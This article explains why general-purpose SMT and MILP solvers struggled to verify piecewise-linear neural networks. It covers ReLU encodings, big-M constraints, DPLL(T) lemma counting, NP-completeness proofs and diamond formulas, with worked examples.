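# Why general-purpose SMT and MILP solvers failed on piecewise-linear neural networks

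## Neural networks, safety queries and the solvers they were given to

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a given range. Testing cannot do this because it checks inputs one at a time and the range contains infinitely many. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) traces automated verification to a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, who encoded a small network as a set of constraints and gave them to an existing general-purpose solver. Over the next seven years, other groups tried this with other networks and most of the well-known solvers. Most runs timed out, often on networks with a few dozen neurons, although the same solvers were handling large industrial problems. The cause could be the problem itself, the solvers' algorithms or the way researchers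 encoded the networks. These are hard to separate because the result of any solver test also depends on the encoding.

### Networks and phases

The networks are feed-forward, meaning that values pass in one direction from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant, and applies an activation function. For a whole layer this is v′ = f(Wv + b), where v holds the previous layer's values, v′ the new layer's values, W the learned weights, and b the constants, and f is the activation function. Without f, the layers would reduce to a single linear map, which would be easy to verify.

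The most common activation function f today is the ReLU, max(0, x), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Many earlier networks used saturating activations, which level off at both ends, such as the logistic sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) or a clipped line that follows x between −1 and 1 and stays flat outside that range. The ReLU and the clipped line consist of straight pieces, but the sigmoid is curved, so a solver that handles only linear arithmetic needs an approximation of it.

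A neuron's phase is the linear piece of the activation function it is on. A ReLU has two phases, active (input positive, output equal to input) and inactive (output 0), and a clipped line has three. A phase pattern assigns a phase to every neuron. Fixing the pattern turns every activation function into a linear equation, plus an inequality that keeps the neuron on its chosen piece, so the whole network becomes linear.

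*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses an example small enough to check by hand. One input x feeds two ReLUs, with weight 1 to one and −1 to the other, and the output is their sum, y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). This equals |x|, although the paper describes the output as always identical to the input, which is true only for x ≥ 0. The question is whether y can reach 0.5 when x lies between 0 and 1.

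| ReLU on x | ReLU on −x | What the pattern implies | Can y reach 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x = 0, y = 0 | no |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0, y = x | yes, at x = 0.5 |
| inactive | active | x ≤ 0, y = −x | no, since x must be 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x = 0, y = 0 | no |

Each row is a linear program, the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, sometimes while making a linear quantity as large or small as possible. Linear programs are relatively easy to solve. Bixby (2012), in *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, writes that solvers commonly handle several hundred thousand constraints and variables without difficulty. But a network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ phase patterns, and therefore 2ⁿ rows. Each of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLUs, which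 gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. That is too many to check one by one, so a solver has to rule out large groups of them at once.

### The query

A property of a network has the form "if the input satisfies this, the output satisfies that". Verifiers search for a violation, which is an allowed input whose output breaks the property. This search is called the query. SAT means that a violating input exists, and the solver returns it. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property is proved. In the example above, the property "y stays below 0.5 for x between 0 and 1" gives SAT, with x = 0.5 as the counterexample. If the input range is narrowed to 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4, all four rows fail, so the answer is UNSAT and the property holds for every number in the range. Katz and colleagues contrast this with an earlier way of certifying the collision-avoidance system, in which 1.5 million simulated encounters could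 not exclude a fault between the tested points.

The two answers take different amounts of work. A solver can return SAT once it finds one pattern that works, which may happen early, but it must rule out every pattern before returning UNSAT, regardless of the order in which it checks them.

A method is sound if its SAT and UNSAT answers are always right, and complete if it can always reach one of them. Checking every phase pattern is sound and complete. A method that only computes a rough outer estimate of the possible outputs is usually incomplete, because when the estimate overlaps the forbidden region, the method can't tell whether any real output lies there and has to answer "don't know". A complete method can still be slow. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst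 case.

### How an SMT solver works

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver checks whether a logical combination of arithmetic constraints can be satisfied, such as "this inequality holds, and so does at least one of those two". A Boolean engine handles the "and", "or" and "not", while a separate arithmetic solver handles the numbers. The arithmetic solver can only process lists of constraints with no "or" in them.

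De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, give the example formula "a ≥ 3 is false, and either a ≥ 3 or a ≥ 5". The Boolean engine receives this as "not p, and either p or q", where p stands for a ≥ 3 and q for a ≥ 5. It finds the assignment p false, q true. The arithmetic solver translates this back into a < 3 and a ≥ 5 and finds that no number satisfies both. It returns a theory lemma, a clause that forbids the combination, which here is "either p is true or q is false". With that clause added, the Boolean engine finds no satisfying assignment, and the answer is UNSAT.

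Real solvers do not wait for a full assignment before they consult the arithmetic. They interleave the two in a scheme with the name DPLL(T), after the initials of the Boolean algorithm's inventors and T for the theory, here linear arithmetic. For a ReLU network it runs roughly like this:

1. The Boolean engine makes a case split: it guesses a phase for some neuron.
2. It propagates, setting whatever else follows from the guess by pure logic.
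3. The arithmetic solver checks whether the constraints chosen so far can hold together. It may also report that they force some other constraint, which saves a later guess.
4. If they cannot hold together, the arithmetic solver returns a theory lemma. The engine keeps the lemma and backtracks, sometimes over several guesses at once.
5. The loop ends with SAT when every choice is made and the arithmetic is consistent, and with UNSAT when a conflict remains and there is no guess left to undo.

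An SMT solver can beat plain enumeration because of the lemma in step 4. With n ReLUs, a lemma that involves the phases of only three neurons removes an eighth of all patterns, while one that involves all n removes a single pattern. In *A Fast Linear-Arithmetic Solver for DPLL(T)*, Dutertre and de Moura report dramatic improvements in solvers whose explanations contain no superfluous constraints, compared with a predecessor without this feature.

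Their own arithmetic solver is a version of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs since the late 1940s. It first gives each sum its own variable, so that x + y ≤ 2 becomes an equation s = x + y and a bound s ≤ 2. The equations then stay fixed for the whole run, and only the bounds change. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a variable is outside its bounds, the algorithm searches that variable's equation for another variable that its bounds allow to move in the direction needed, swaps the roles of the two (a pivot) and adjusts the values. If there is no such variable, there is a conflict, and the bounds on the variables in that one equation explain it. For example, if s = x + y, the bounds x ≤ 2, y ≤ 2 and s ≥ 5 cannot all hold. Backtracking takes almost no work, because the solver only has to restore the old bounds. This method seems to suit a network,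 because the network's weights never change during a query.

The solvers' arithmetic suits neural networks less well. SMT solvers usually compute with exact fractions so that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is slower than floating-point arithmetic by an order of magnitude or more. In *On using floating-point computations to help an exact linear arithmetic decision procedure*, Monniaux (2009) found that exact simplex was fast on typical program-analysis problems, where each inequality has few variables and small coefficients, but slow on denser ones. In a fully connected network, each neuron's equation includes every neuron in the previous layer, and the trained weights have many digits.

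### How a MILP solver works

A mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solver optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, a 0–1 variable can record each neuron's phase, and the solver can search for the largest output that any allowed input produces.

The basic algorithm in MILP solvers is branch and bound. The solver first lets the 0/1 variables take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program called the LP relaxation. Every solution of the original problem is also a solution of the relaxation, so the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the true optimum. If every 0/1 variable is 0 or 1 in the relaxed optimum, it is also a solution of the original problem. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, such as 0.5, and branches. It makes one copy of the problem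 with that variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1, then solves the relaxation of each.

According to Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a branch can also end early if the relaxation has no solution, which means the stricter original has none, or if the relaxation's optimum is worse than the best genuine solution so far. Verification adds a similar cut-off. Suppose the property is that the output stays below 10, and that with one neuron inactive the relaxation's maximum is 8. Then no input in that half of the problem can break the property, and the solver discards up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ patterns after one linear program. If the maximum had been 50, the solver could not have ruled out a violation and would have had to branch again. Solvers tighten the relaxation with extra inequalities, called cutting planes, that remove fractional solutions and keep all the whole-number ones.

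### Why success looked likely

NP-completeness did not rule out solving these queries in practice. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-complete, and de Moura and Bjørner report that solvers check formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. Lecture slides hosted by the software-verification company Certora describe a lesson from around 2000, that many real problems never show the worst-case behaviour that theory allows. The slides recommend translating a problem into logic for a general solver rather than building a special one.

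By 2010 that advice had a strong record. Barrett and Tinelli, in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, list processor verification, test generation, planning and scheduling among the uses of SMT. According to de Moura and Bjørner, a single developer could verify properties of programs with several hundred thousand lines of code, and Microsoft found overflow bugs in its own products by connecting an SMT solver to a code-analysis tool. They also give the example of two jobs that need the same machine, so one must end before the other starts. Choosing which goes first means choosing between two linear inequalities, much as a ReLU is a choice between two linear pieces. But each scheduling inequality compares only two start times, so a fast graph algorithm can check a whole set of them. That algorithm can't handle a neuron with fifty inputs, which relates many more variables at once.

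MILP solvers had improved even more. Bixby ran 1,892 real-world models through twelve successive versions of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, on identical machines. Multiplying the gains from version to version gave a more than 29,000-fold speed-up from better algorithms alone.

As background to their tests, Pulina and Tacchella (2012) cite the "success stories" of SMT solvers and the solvers' steady gains in the annual competition. They describe network verification as both a promising domain and an outstanding challenge.

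### The solvers

These are the names that recur in the experiments:

- Z3 is an SMT solver from Microsoft Research, in wide use for program analysis.
- Yices is an SMT solver from SRI International, the institute where Dutertre and de Moura developed their simplex method.
- MathSAT is an SMT solver from Trento in Italy.
- CVC is a series of SMT solvers that began at Stanford; the experiments of 2017 used CVC4.
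- HySAT and its successor iSAT, from Oldenburg and Freiburg, accept curved functions such as the exponential directly and work with intervals of possible values.
- Gurobi is a commercial MILP solver, first released in 2009.

*Simplex with Sum of Infeasibilities for SMT* identifies the Dutertre–de Moura algorithm as the core of linear arithmetic in four of these solvers: CVC4, MathSAT, Yices and Z3. If all four fail on the same query, that is therefore weaker evidence than four unrelated failures would be.

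### What a timeout shows

Researchers give each run a time limit, which was four hours in the comparison by Katz and colleagues. A run that reaches the limit has produced neither SAT nor UNSAT, so it doesn't show whether the property is true or how much longer the solver would have needed.

MILP research shows how badly one can misread such a result. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold et al., 2022) compares solvers from the start and end of that period. On one problem, the old software, running on an old computer, took more than 32 hours and 28,354 branch-and-bound nodes, while the new software took 2.67 seconds and a single node. Faster hardware explains only about a 20-fold speedup on average, so most of that gain came from no longer having to branch. The choice of solver also matters. Around 2010, the three main commercial MILP solvers were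 equally fast on average, but on individual problems the fastest could be 1,000 times faster than the slowest.

A single timeout is evidence about only one version of one solver, with one encoding, on one query. A series of timeouts is more informative, especially if running times climb steeply as the networks grow, or if solvers with different algorithms fail at the same size. Even then, the difficulty may come from the formulation. Koch and colleagues mention several old problems that the newest general solvers still cannot solve without reformulation or special-purpose code.

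## How networks were written as SMT and MILP problems

To search for a violation, a solver needs the network written as constraints. Each neuron's weighted sum is already a linear equation, so the main task is encoding the activation function. In the formulas below, x is a neuron's weighted sum plus its bias, and y is the neuron's output.

### If-then-else for SMT solvers

Most SMT solvers read a common language, SMT-LIB, which puts each operator before its arguments. Katz and colleagues used it to write each ReLU as a single line:

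```
(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
```

"Ite" stands for if-then-else, so the line means that y equals x if x ≥ 0, and equals 0 otherwise. It is shorthand for a disjunction with one side for each phase:

(x ≥ 0 and y = x) or (x < 0 and y = 0)

This encoding is exact, since x and y satisfy it only if y = max(0, x). The Boolean engine chooses the phase by choosing which side of the "or" to satisfy.

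A full query also needs the input range and the property. *Leveraging Satisfiability Modulo Theory Solvers for Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) gives an example for a network that predicts two temperatures and the torque of an electric motor from nine other measurements. The query limits each measurement to a narrow band, such as 0.01 to 0.21, and the property is that no output moves by 0.1 or more. Because the solver looks for a violation, the query states the opposite of the property. It requires at least one of the three outputs to be too low or too high, which adds a six-way "or" to the ones from the neurons.

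### Big-M constraints for MILP solvers

A MILP has no "or". All its constraints apply at once, so the modeller needs a way to make some of them harmless. The usual trick is to add a 0/1 variable multiplied by a large constant M. For one value of the variable the constraint has its full force, and for the other it is too loose to matter. Katz and colleagues gave each ReLU two such variables, b_on and b_off, and six constraints:

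| Constraint | Active: b_on = 1, b_off = 0 | Inactive: b_on = 0, b_off = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| b_on + b_off = 1 | true | true |
| y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 | y ≥ 0 |
| x − y − M·b_off ≤ 0 | x ≤ y | x − y ≤ M |
| x − y + M·b_off ≥ 0 | x ≥ y | x − y ≥ −M |
| y − M·b_on ≤ 0 | y ≤ M | y ≤ 0 |
| x − M·b_on ≤ 0 | x ≤ M | x ≤ 0 |

In the active column, x ≤ y and x ≥ y give y = x, and since y ≥ 0, x ≥ 0 too. In the inactive column, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ 0 give y = 0, and x can be at most 0. The entries that still contain M only keep x and y within M of zero. Katz and colleagues treat M as infinite, so for them these entries have no effect.

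In the actual file, though, M is a finite number, and the encoding is exact only if no neuron's sum can exceed it. Suppose M is 10 and some allowed input takes a neuron's sum to 12. The constraint x ≤ M excludes that input, and if it was the only input that violated the property, the solver returns UNSAT when the right answer is SAT. Making M huge avoids this but weakens the LP relaxation, and *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it also leads to numerical trouble.

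Since b_off is always 1 − b_on, one variable is enough. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, use the more common form, which has a single 0/1 variable a and limits l ≤ x ≤ u specific to each neuron:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 turns the bottom constraint into y ≤ x, so y = x. Setting a = 0 turns y ≤ u·a into y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ x then gives x ≤ 0. For a neuron whose sum lies between −2 and 3, the two constraints containing a are y ≤ 3a and y ≤ x + 2(1 − a). The constraint y ≥ x always applies in this form, whereas a term in M can loosen it in the two-variable form. With a suitable M, both forms allow the same values of x and y when the 0/1 variables are whole numbers, but their LP relaxations differ.

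The limits can also make the 0/1 variable unnecessary. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active and y = x, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable and introduce a variable only for the unstable ones. They compute the limits either by interval arithmetic, which adds up the smallest possible contributions of the incoming values to get l and the largest to get u, or by solving linear programs, which is slower but gives tighter limits. They report that several earlier MILP verifiers used symmetric limits −M and M, with M the larger of −l and u, so the neuron with limits −2 and 3 would get −3 and 3.

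*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) lists ten papers from 2017 to 2020 that use a big-M encoding, and *EnerGNN* (2026) still uses the one-variable form. One way to avoid choosing M is to use an indicator constraint, which directly states "if a = 1, then this inequality holds". Many modern solvers accept these constraints and work out the constants themselves. *ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) describes another way, which splits the sum into positive and negative parts, x = y − t with y and t both at least 0, and requires one of them to be zero.

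These encodings are all compact. For a 300-ReLU collision-avoidance network, the SMT file needs 300 if-then-else lines, and the two-variable MILP needs 600 binary variables and 1,800 constraints besides the weighted sums. Solvers routinely handle far larger linear programs, so file size does not explain the timeouts.

### Clipped lines and sigmoids

An encoding that handles ReLUs can also handle a clipped line, because clipping x to the range from 0 to 1 is the same as computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). Below 0, both terms are 0. Between 0 and 1, only ReLU(x) is active, so the result is x. Above 1, the result is x − (x − 1) = 1. The neuron therefore has three phases, but two ReLUs have four phase patterns. The fourth, with ReLU(x) inactive and ReLU(x − 1) active, is impossible because x would have to be both below 0 and above 1. A solver given the two-ReLU version has to rule this pattern out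 for each neuron, while a nested if-then-else has only the three real cases. Clipping to the range from −1 to 1 can be written as ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The NP-completeness proof by Katz and colleagues also relies on clipping on one side. They compute 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)), where each q is 0 or 1. The result is 1 if at least one q is 1 and 0 otherwise, so a single ReLU acts as a logical "or". They combine these pieces to turn any Boolean formula made of three-way "or" clauses into a ReLU network, with extra ReLUs that force each input close to 0 or 1. A fast method for all network queries would therefore also solve Boolean satisfiability quickly.

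In 2010 Pulina and Tacchella approximated the logistic sigmoid by enclosing the curve in a row of boxes of equal width. *Verification of Sigmoidal Artificial Neural Networks using iSAT* (Grundt, Jurj and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar encoding. It divides the range from −8 to 8 into 32 intervals of width 0.5 and adds an unbounded interval at each end, for 34 pieces per neuron. Each interval becomes an implication, for example "if x is between 0 and 0.5, then y is between 0.5 and 0.622". With p pieces per neuron, n neurons have up to pⁿ combinations. Ten of these sigmoid neurons have up to about 2 × 10¹⁵, compared with 1,024 for ten ReLUs.

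The boxes contain the whole curve, so the approximation allows everything that the real network can do. An UNSAT result therefore holds for the real network, but a SAT result may not. For example, a query might be whether a single neuron with x between 0 and 0.2 can reach y = 0.6. It can't, because the sigmoid of 0.2 is about 0.55. But the box allows any y up to 0.622, so the solver may return x = 0.1 and y = 0.6. Running the real neuron on x = 0.1 gives 0.525, which shows that this counterexample is spurious. Halving the width of the boxes settles the query, since y then stays below 0.563 for x between 0 and 0.25, but it raises the number of pieces per neuron from 34 to 66.

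Pulina and Tacchella automated this cycle of checking and refining. According to *Thoughts on "An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks"* (2016), a spurious counterexample triggers a refinement in their method, but the method does not use it to choose where to refine. An encoding can also use sloping line segments, which follow the curve more closely than boxes. But if the encoding has no margin for the gap between the segments and the curve, even an UNSAT result is unreliable, because the proof is about a slightly different network.

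Approximations of ReLUs are easier to refine than approximations of sigmoids. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the natural way to refine an approximation of a piecewise-linear activation is to split on its phases. Each phase is linear, so nothing is left to refine after the split, whereas no finite number of straight pieces reproduces a sigmoid. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022) adds that piecewise bounds make the number of constraints grow exponentially from layer to layer. Most approximation-based verifiers therefore use just one line above the curve and one below it.

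Solvers that accept the exponential function don't need a piecewise approximation of the sigmoid. Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, gave the sigmoid directly to iSAT3, a later version of iSAT. But iSAT3 may stop with a "candidate solution", a small box of values in which each constraint can be satisfied separately, though perhaps not all at once. Grundt and colleagues found that, within iSAT, approximating the sigmoid with boxes was clearly slower than using the exact function. For that solver, the approximation added cases without simplifying the arithmetic enough to make up for them.

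### A small example in both encodings

A network that adds up absolute values is simple enough to encode in full. It has k inputs x₁, …, xₖ, each between −1 and 1. Each input feeds a pair of ReLUs that computes its absolute value, as in the earlier one-input example, and the output is the sum of all 2k ReLUs:

Y = [ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁)] + … + [ReLU(xₖ) + ReLU(−xₖ)] = |x₁| + … + |xₖ|

The query is whether Y can reach 1.5k. No absolute value exceeds 1, so Y's maximum is k and the answer is UNSAT. A person can see this by considering one input at a time. But the network has 2²ᵏ phase patterns, which is about a million for k = 10 and about 10¹⁵ for k = 25, when the network has only 50 neurons.

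For k = 1 there is one input x, and r and s can stand for the two ReLU outputs. The SMT version is:

```
(declare-const x Real)
(declare-const r Real)
(declare-const s Real)
(assert (and (>= x (- 1)) (<= x 1)))
(assert (= r (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
(assert (= s (ite (>= (- x) 0) (- x) 0)))
(assert (>= (+ r s) 1.5))
(check-sat)
```

The MILP version, in the one-variable form with symmetric limits, is:

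```
-1 <= x <= 1
r >= 0,   r >= x,    r <= M*a,   r <= x + M*(1 - a)
s >= 0,   s >= -x,   s <= M*b,   s <= -x + M*(1 - b)
r + s >= 1.5
a and b are each 0 or 1
```

Any M of at least 1 makes this exact, because both sums, x and −x, lie between −1 and 1. Without the line that demands 1.5, the four phase patterns allow the following:

| r | s | x in the SMT version | x in the MILP version | Largest Y |
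|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | above 0, up to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 up to, but below, 0 | −1 to 0 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | none | 0 | 0 |

The versions differ only at x = 0. The if-then-else line counts a sum of exactly 0 as active, so two inactive neurons would need x < 0 and −x < 0 together, which is impossible. A MILP has no strict inequalities, so a sum of 0 can count as active or inactive. Both versions are still UNSAT, because Y never exceeds 1 in any row.

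### What the constraints leave out

The encodings are exact, so every fact about the network follows from them, but a solver has to derive most of these facts itself, such as how large a hidden neuron can get. In the SMT version above, only x has explicit lower and upper limits, and r ≤ 1 is not among the constraints. The MILP version includes r ≤ M·a, but this is almost no limit if M is a million. The neuron-specific form of Tjeng and colleagues includes useful limits only because their program computes them before the main search begins.

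The encodings also lack any direct link between the phases of different neurons. In the example, r and s can't both be positive, because r needs a positive x and s a negative one. Yet no constraint contains both a and b, and the two if-then-else lines have only x in common. Neuron-specific limits alone put r and s each between 0 and 1, which still allows r = s = 1. Over all k inputs, that gives Y = 2k, above the 1.5k in the query. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* describes the same weakness in general terms, explaining that the limits on a neuron's inputs affect the 0/1 variable only through the size of the big-M constants, so the shape of the region those inputs can occupy is lost.

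Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calls the SMT encoding straightforward but difficult for even modern solvers. The paper's specialised verifier supplies much of the information missing from this encoding by bounding every node with interval arithmetic, adding a linear approximation of the whole network, and inferring further phases from the ones already chosen.

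## Theory: why SMT solvers had to enumerate cases

SMT solvers timed out on such small networks because they learn little from each failed guess. The queries are also NP-complete, so any known solver will fail on some of them, but that doesn't explain why SMT solvers failed on networks this small.

### The worst case

Katz and colleagues proved NP-hardness using 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula made of three-way "or" clauses. They turned each formula into a network with one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 − x, evaluates each clause with the one-ReLU "or" described earlier, and adds up the results. With m clauses, the output reaches m only if the inputs satisfy every clause.

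Network inputs are real numbers, so the proof also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. For each input x, Katz and colleagues added the expression max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is very small, and required it to lie between 0 and ε. They believed this forced x to within ε of 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) points out that this requirement excludes no value between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0, which is allowed. If every input is 0.5, each clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, so the query is SAT even for a contradictory formula. Sälzer and Lange instead require max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) to equal ½. The left side is |x − ½|, so only x = 0 and x = 1 satisfy the equation.

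Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which says that a computer can check a correct guess in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues guessed an input and ran it through the network, but they didn't show that a suitable input exists with a manageable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the phase pattern, which leaves a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. The ReLUs are therefore the source of the hardness. If their number stays below a fixed limit, the query takes polynomial time, however many inputs and linear constraints it has. Without such a limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and also for networks whose weights and constants take only three values (zero, one positive and one negative).

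In the worst case, an SMT solver goes through all 2ⁿ phase patterns. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that the Boolean engine may end up trying both sides of every ReLU's "or" and calling simplex for each combination.

### Why the worst case explains too little

NP-hardness describes only the hardest networks of each size, and a trained network may be much easier. Boolean satisfiability is also NP-hard, yet solvers often do well on it. The sum of absolute values from the previous section is easy for a person.

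The figure 2ⁿ is also misleading, because most phase patterns can't occur. A neuron in the first hidden layer changes phase where its weighted sum is 0. With two inputs, this boundary is a line in the plane. Three lines cut the plane into at most seven regions, so three neurons can show at most seven of their eight patterns. In general, n neurons in one layer over d inputs have at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

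possible patterns, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The first hidden layer of each collision-avoidance network has 50 neurons over 5 inputs. The formula gives 2,369,936 possible patterns, compared with 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations of phases. Fewer than one combination in 400 million can occur. If a program could list the possible ones directly and solve each linear program in a millisecond, it would finish the layer in about 40 minutes.

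Deeper layers multiply the count. Within one region of the first layer, the second layer's sums are again linear functions of the five inputs, so the second layer divides that region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Applying this bound to all six hidden layers gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ patterns, which is about 10⁵² times fewer than 2³⁰⁰ but still far too many to list.

An SMT solver can exclude impossible patterns, but it has to discover them through arithmetic. Any six neurons over five inputs have 64 combinations of phases but divide the input space into at most 63 regions, so at least one combination is impossible, and a short lemma about the six phases can exclude it. However, a layer of 50 neurons contains 15,890,700 groups of six, and the solver finds the lemmas one at a time as its guesses fail.

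### Clauses that never connect two neurons

Boolean solvers can handle huge formulas partly because one guess can settle many variables. Their main deduction rule, unit propagation, is that if all parts of an "or" except one are false, the remaining part must be true. For example, given the clause "not a, or b", guessing that a is true forces b to be true, which may force another variable through another clause. If the deductions end in a contradiction, the solver traces them back to a subset of the guesses that is enough to cause it, then adds a clause that forbids this subset (Monniaux, 2016, *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory*).

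For a ReLU with input x and output y, the if-then-else line becomes two clauses:

- x < 0, or y = x
- x ≥ 0, or y = 0

The Boolean engine treats each atom (an indivisible statement such as x ≥ 0 or y = x) as a true-or-false variable and ignores its arithmetic meaning. If it sets x ≥ 0 to true, the first clause forces y = x, and propagation stops there because no clause for any other neuron contains these atoms. The weights that connect the neurons are in the arithmetic solver's equations, which have no "or" and so produce no clauses. Apart from a clause or two for the property, the Boolean engine has nothing that rules out any of the 2ⁿ patterns, so the arithmetic solver has to rule them out.

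The arithmetic solver also lacks information, because it works only with the constraints that the Boolean engine has chosen so far. Until the engine picks a neuron's phase, simplex has neither y = x nor y = 0, so it allows y to be a million while x is −1. A single undecided neuron can therefore take whatever value the query needs, and conflicts tend to appear only after the engine has set many phases. In a MILP solver, the LP relaxation keeps at least some constraint on y throughout.

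The order of the guesses also matters. *Learning to Split* (2025) gives a toy network in which guessing that one neuron is inactive immediately contradicts the property, which removes half of the search. If the verifier starts with a different neuron, neither guess resolves its case, and the verifier has to keep splitting.

### Counting lemmas in the running example

The network that adds up absolute values is simple enough to count the lemmas exactly. Let rᵢ be the output of the ReLU on xᵢ and sᵢ the output of the ReLU on −xᵢ. The query is whether Y, the sum of these outputs, can reach 1.5k, which is 3 for k = 2. Leaving aside inputs that are exactly 0, there are four cases:

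| Signs | Equations for the chosen phases | Y | Largest Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | r₁ = x₁, s₁ = 0, r₂ = x₂, s₂ = 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | r₁ = x₁, s₁ = 0, r₂ = 0, s₂ = −x₂ | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | r₁ = 0, s₁ = −x₁, r₂ = x₂, s₂ = 0 | −x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | r₁ = 0, s₁ = −x₁, r₂ = 0, s₂ = −x₂ | −x₁ − x₂ | 2 |

In each row, simplex finds that Y can't reach 3 and returns a lemma that forbids the four equations together. The lemma needs all four. Without s₁ = 0 in the first row, for instance, s₁ could be 3 and there would be no conflict. One lemma can't cover two rows, so the solver needs four lemmas. The first and third rows share no upper limit on r₁ or s₁, so the equations they share are consistent with Y = 3.

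With k inputs there are 2ᵏ sign patterns, and each needs its own lemma of 2k equations. A network with k = 30 has only 60 ReLUs but needs 1,073,741,824 lemmas. At a thousand lemmas per second, a solver would take more than 12 days to produce them, and each further input would double the time.

Choosing better guesses cannot avoid this. *A Concurrency Problem with Exponential DPLL(T) Proofs* (Hadarean, Horn and King, 2015) proves a general lower bound on the number of theory lemmas. Take any assignment of true and false to the atoms that satisfies all the original clauses. A proof of UNSAT derives clauses until it reaches a contradiction, so there must be a first clause that the assignment violates. That clause must be a theory lemma, because the assignment satisfies the original clauses and anything that follows by pure logic from earlier clauses. If N such assignments each have exactly one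 minimal arithmetic conflict, and none contains another's conflict, then any proof needs at least N lemmas. The 2ᵏ sign patterns meet these conditions.

The theorem depends on the assumption that the solver uses only atoms from the original formula. A person can solve the example by checking that r₁ + s₁ ≤ 1 whether x₁ is positive, negative or zero, doing the same for every other input, and adding the inequalities. For k = 30 this takes 90 small cases. But "r₁ + s₁ ≤ 1" appears nowhere in the formula, so the Boolean engine has no variable for it. The solver therefore can't record this bound after trying both signs of x₁, and has to try both signs again for every combination of the other inputs.

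Simple limits on each neuron would help, though not as much. Suppose the solver started with r ≤ 1 and s ≤ 1 for every neuron. An undecided pair could then add at most 2 to Y, and a decided pair at most 1. With k = 30, the query requires Y to reach 45, so a conflict appears once the engine has decided 16 pairs, because Y can then be at most 16 + 2 × 14 = 44. The minimum number of lemmas falls from 2³⁰ to 2¹⁶, or 65,536.

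### Diamond formulas

SMT researchers already knew this problem from "diamond" formulas before Pulina and Tacchella gave their first network to a solver. Monniaux's version can be read as a job that passes through n stages, each with two routes that form a diamond when drawn as a graph. One route takes at most 2 units of time and then at most 3, and the other takes at most 3 and then at most 2. The solver must decide whether the whole job can take more than 5n units. The answer is UNSAT because no stage can take more than 5, but there are 2ⁿ ways through the stages and the solver has to block them one by one. Monniaux concludes that every pure DPLL(T) solver takes exponential time on these formulas, whatever its heuristics. The sum of absolute values has nearly the same structure, with two signs per input in place of two routes per stage.

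In *Generalizing DPLL to Richer Logics* (2009), McMillan, Kuehlmann and Sagiv ran six solvers from the 2008 SMT competition, including Z3, Yices and MathSAT, on chains of up to 25 diamonds, with a limit of 500 seconds. The running times of all six grew exponentially with the length of the chain. Their own prototype solved every chain in negligible time. It searches by assigning numbers to the variables. When a variable has no possible value left, the prototype combines two of the clauses responsible into a new one, which may contain new atoms.

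The weakness appeared in timing problems that McMillan and colleagues generated from 142 benchmark circuits, as well as in artificial formulas. Yices did best among the competition solvers, but it failed to finish five problems in about 80 seconds, while the prototype solved every one in under 3 seconds. The researchers suspected that Yices had to refute many timing paths individually.

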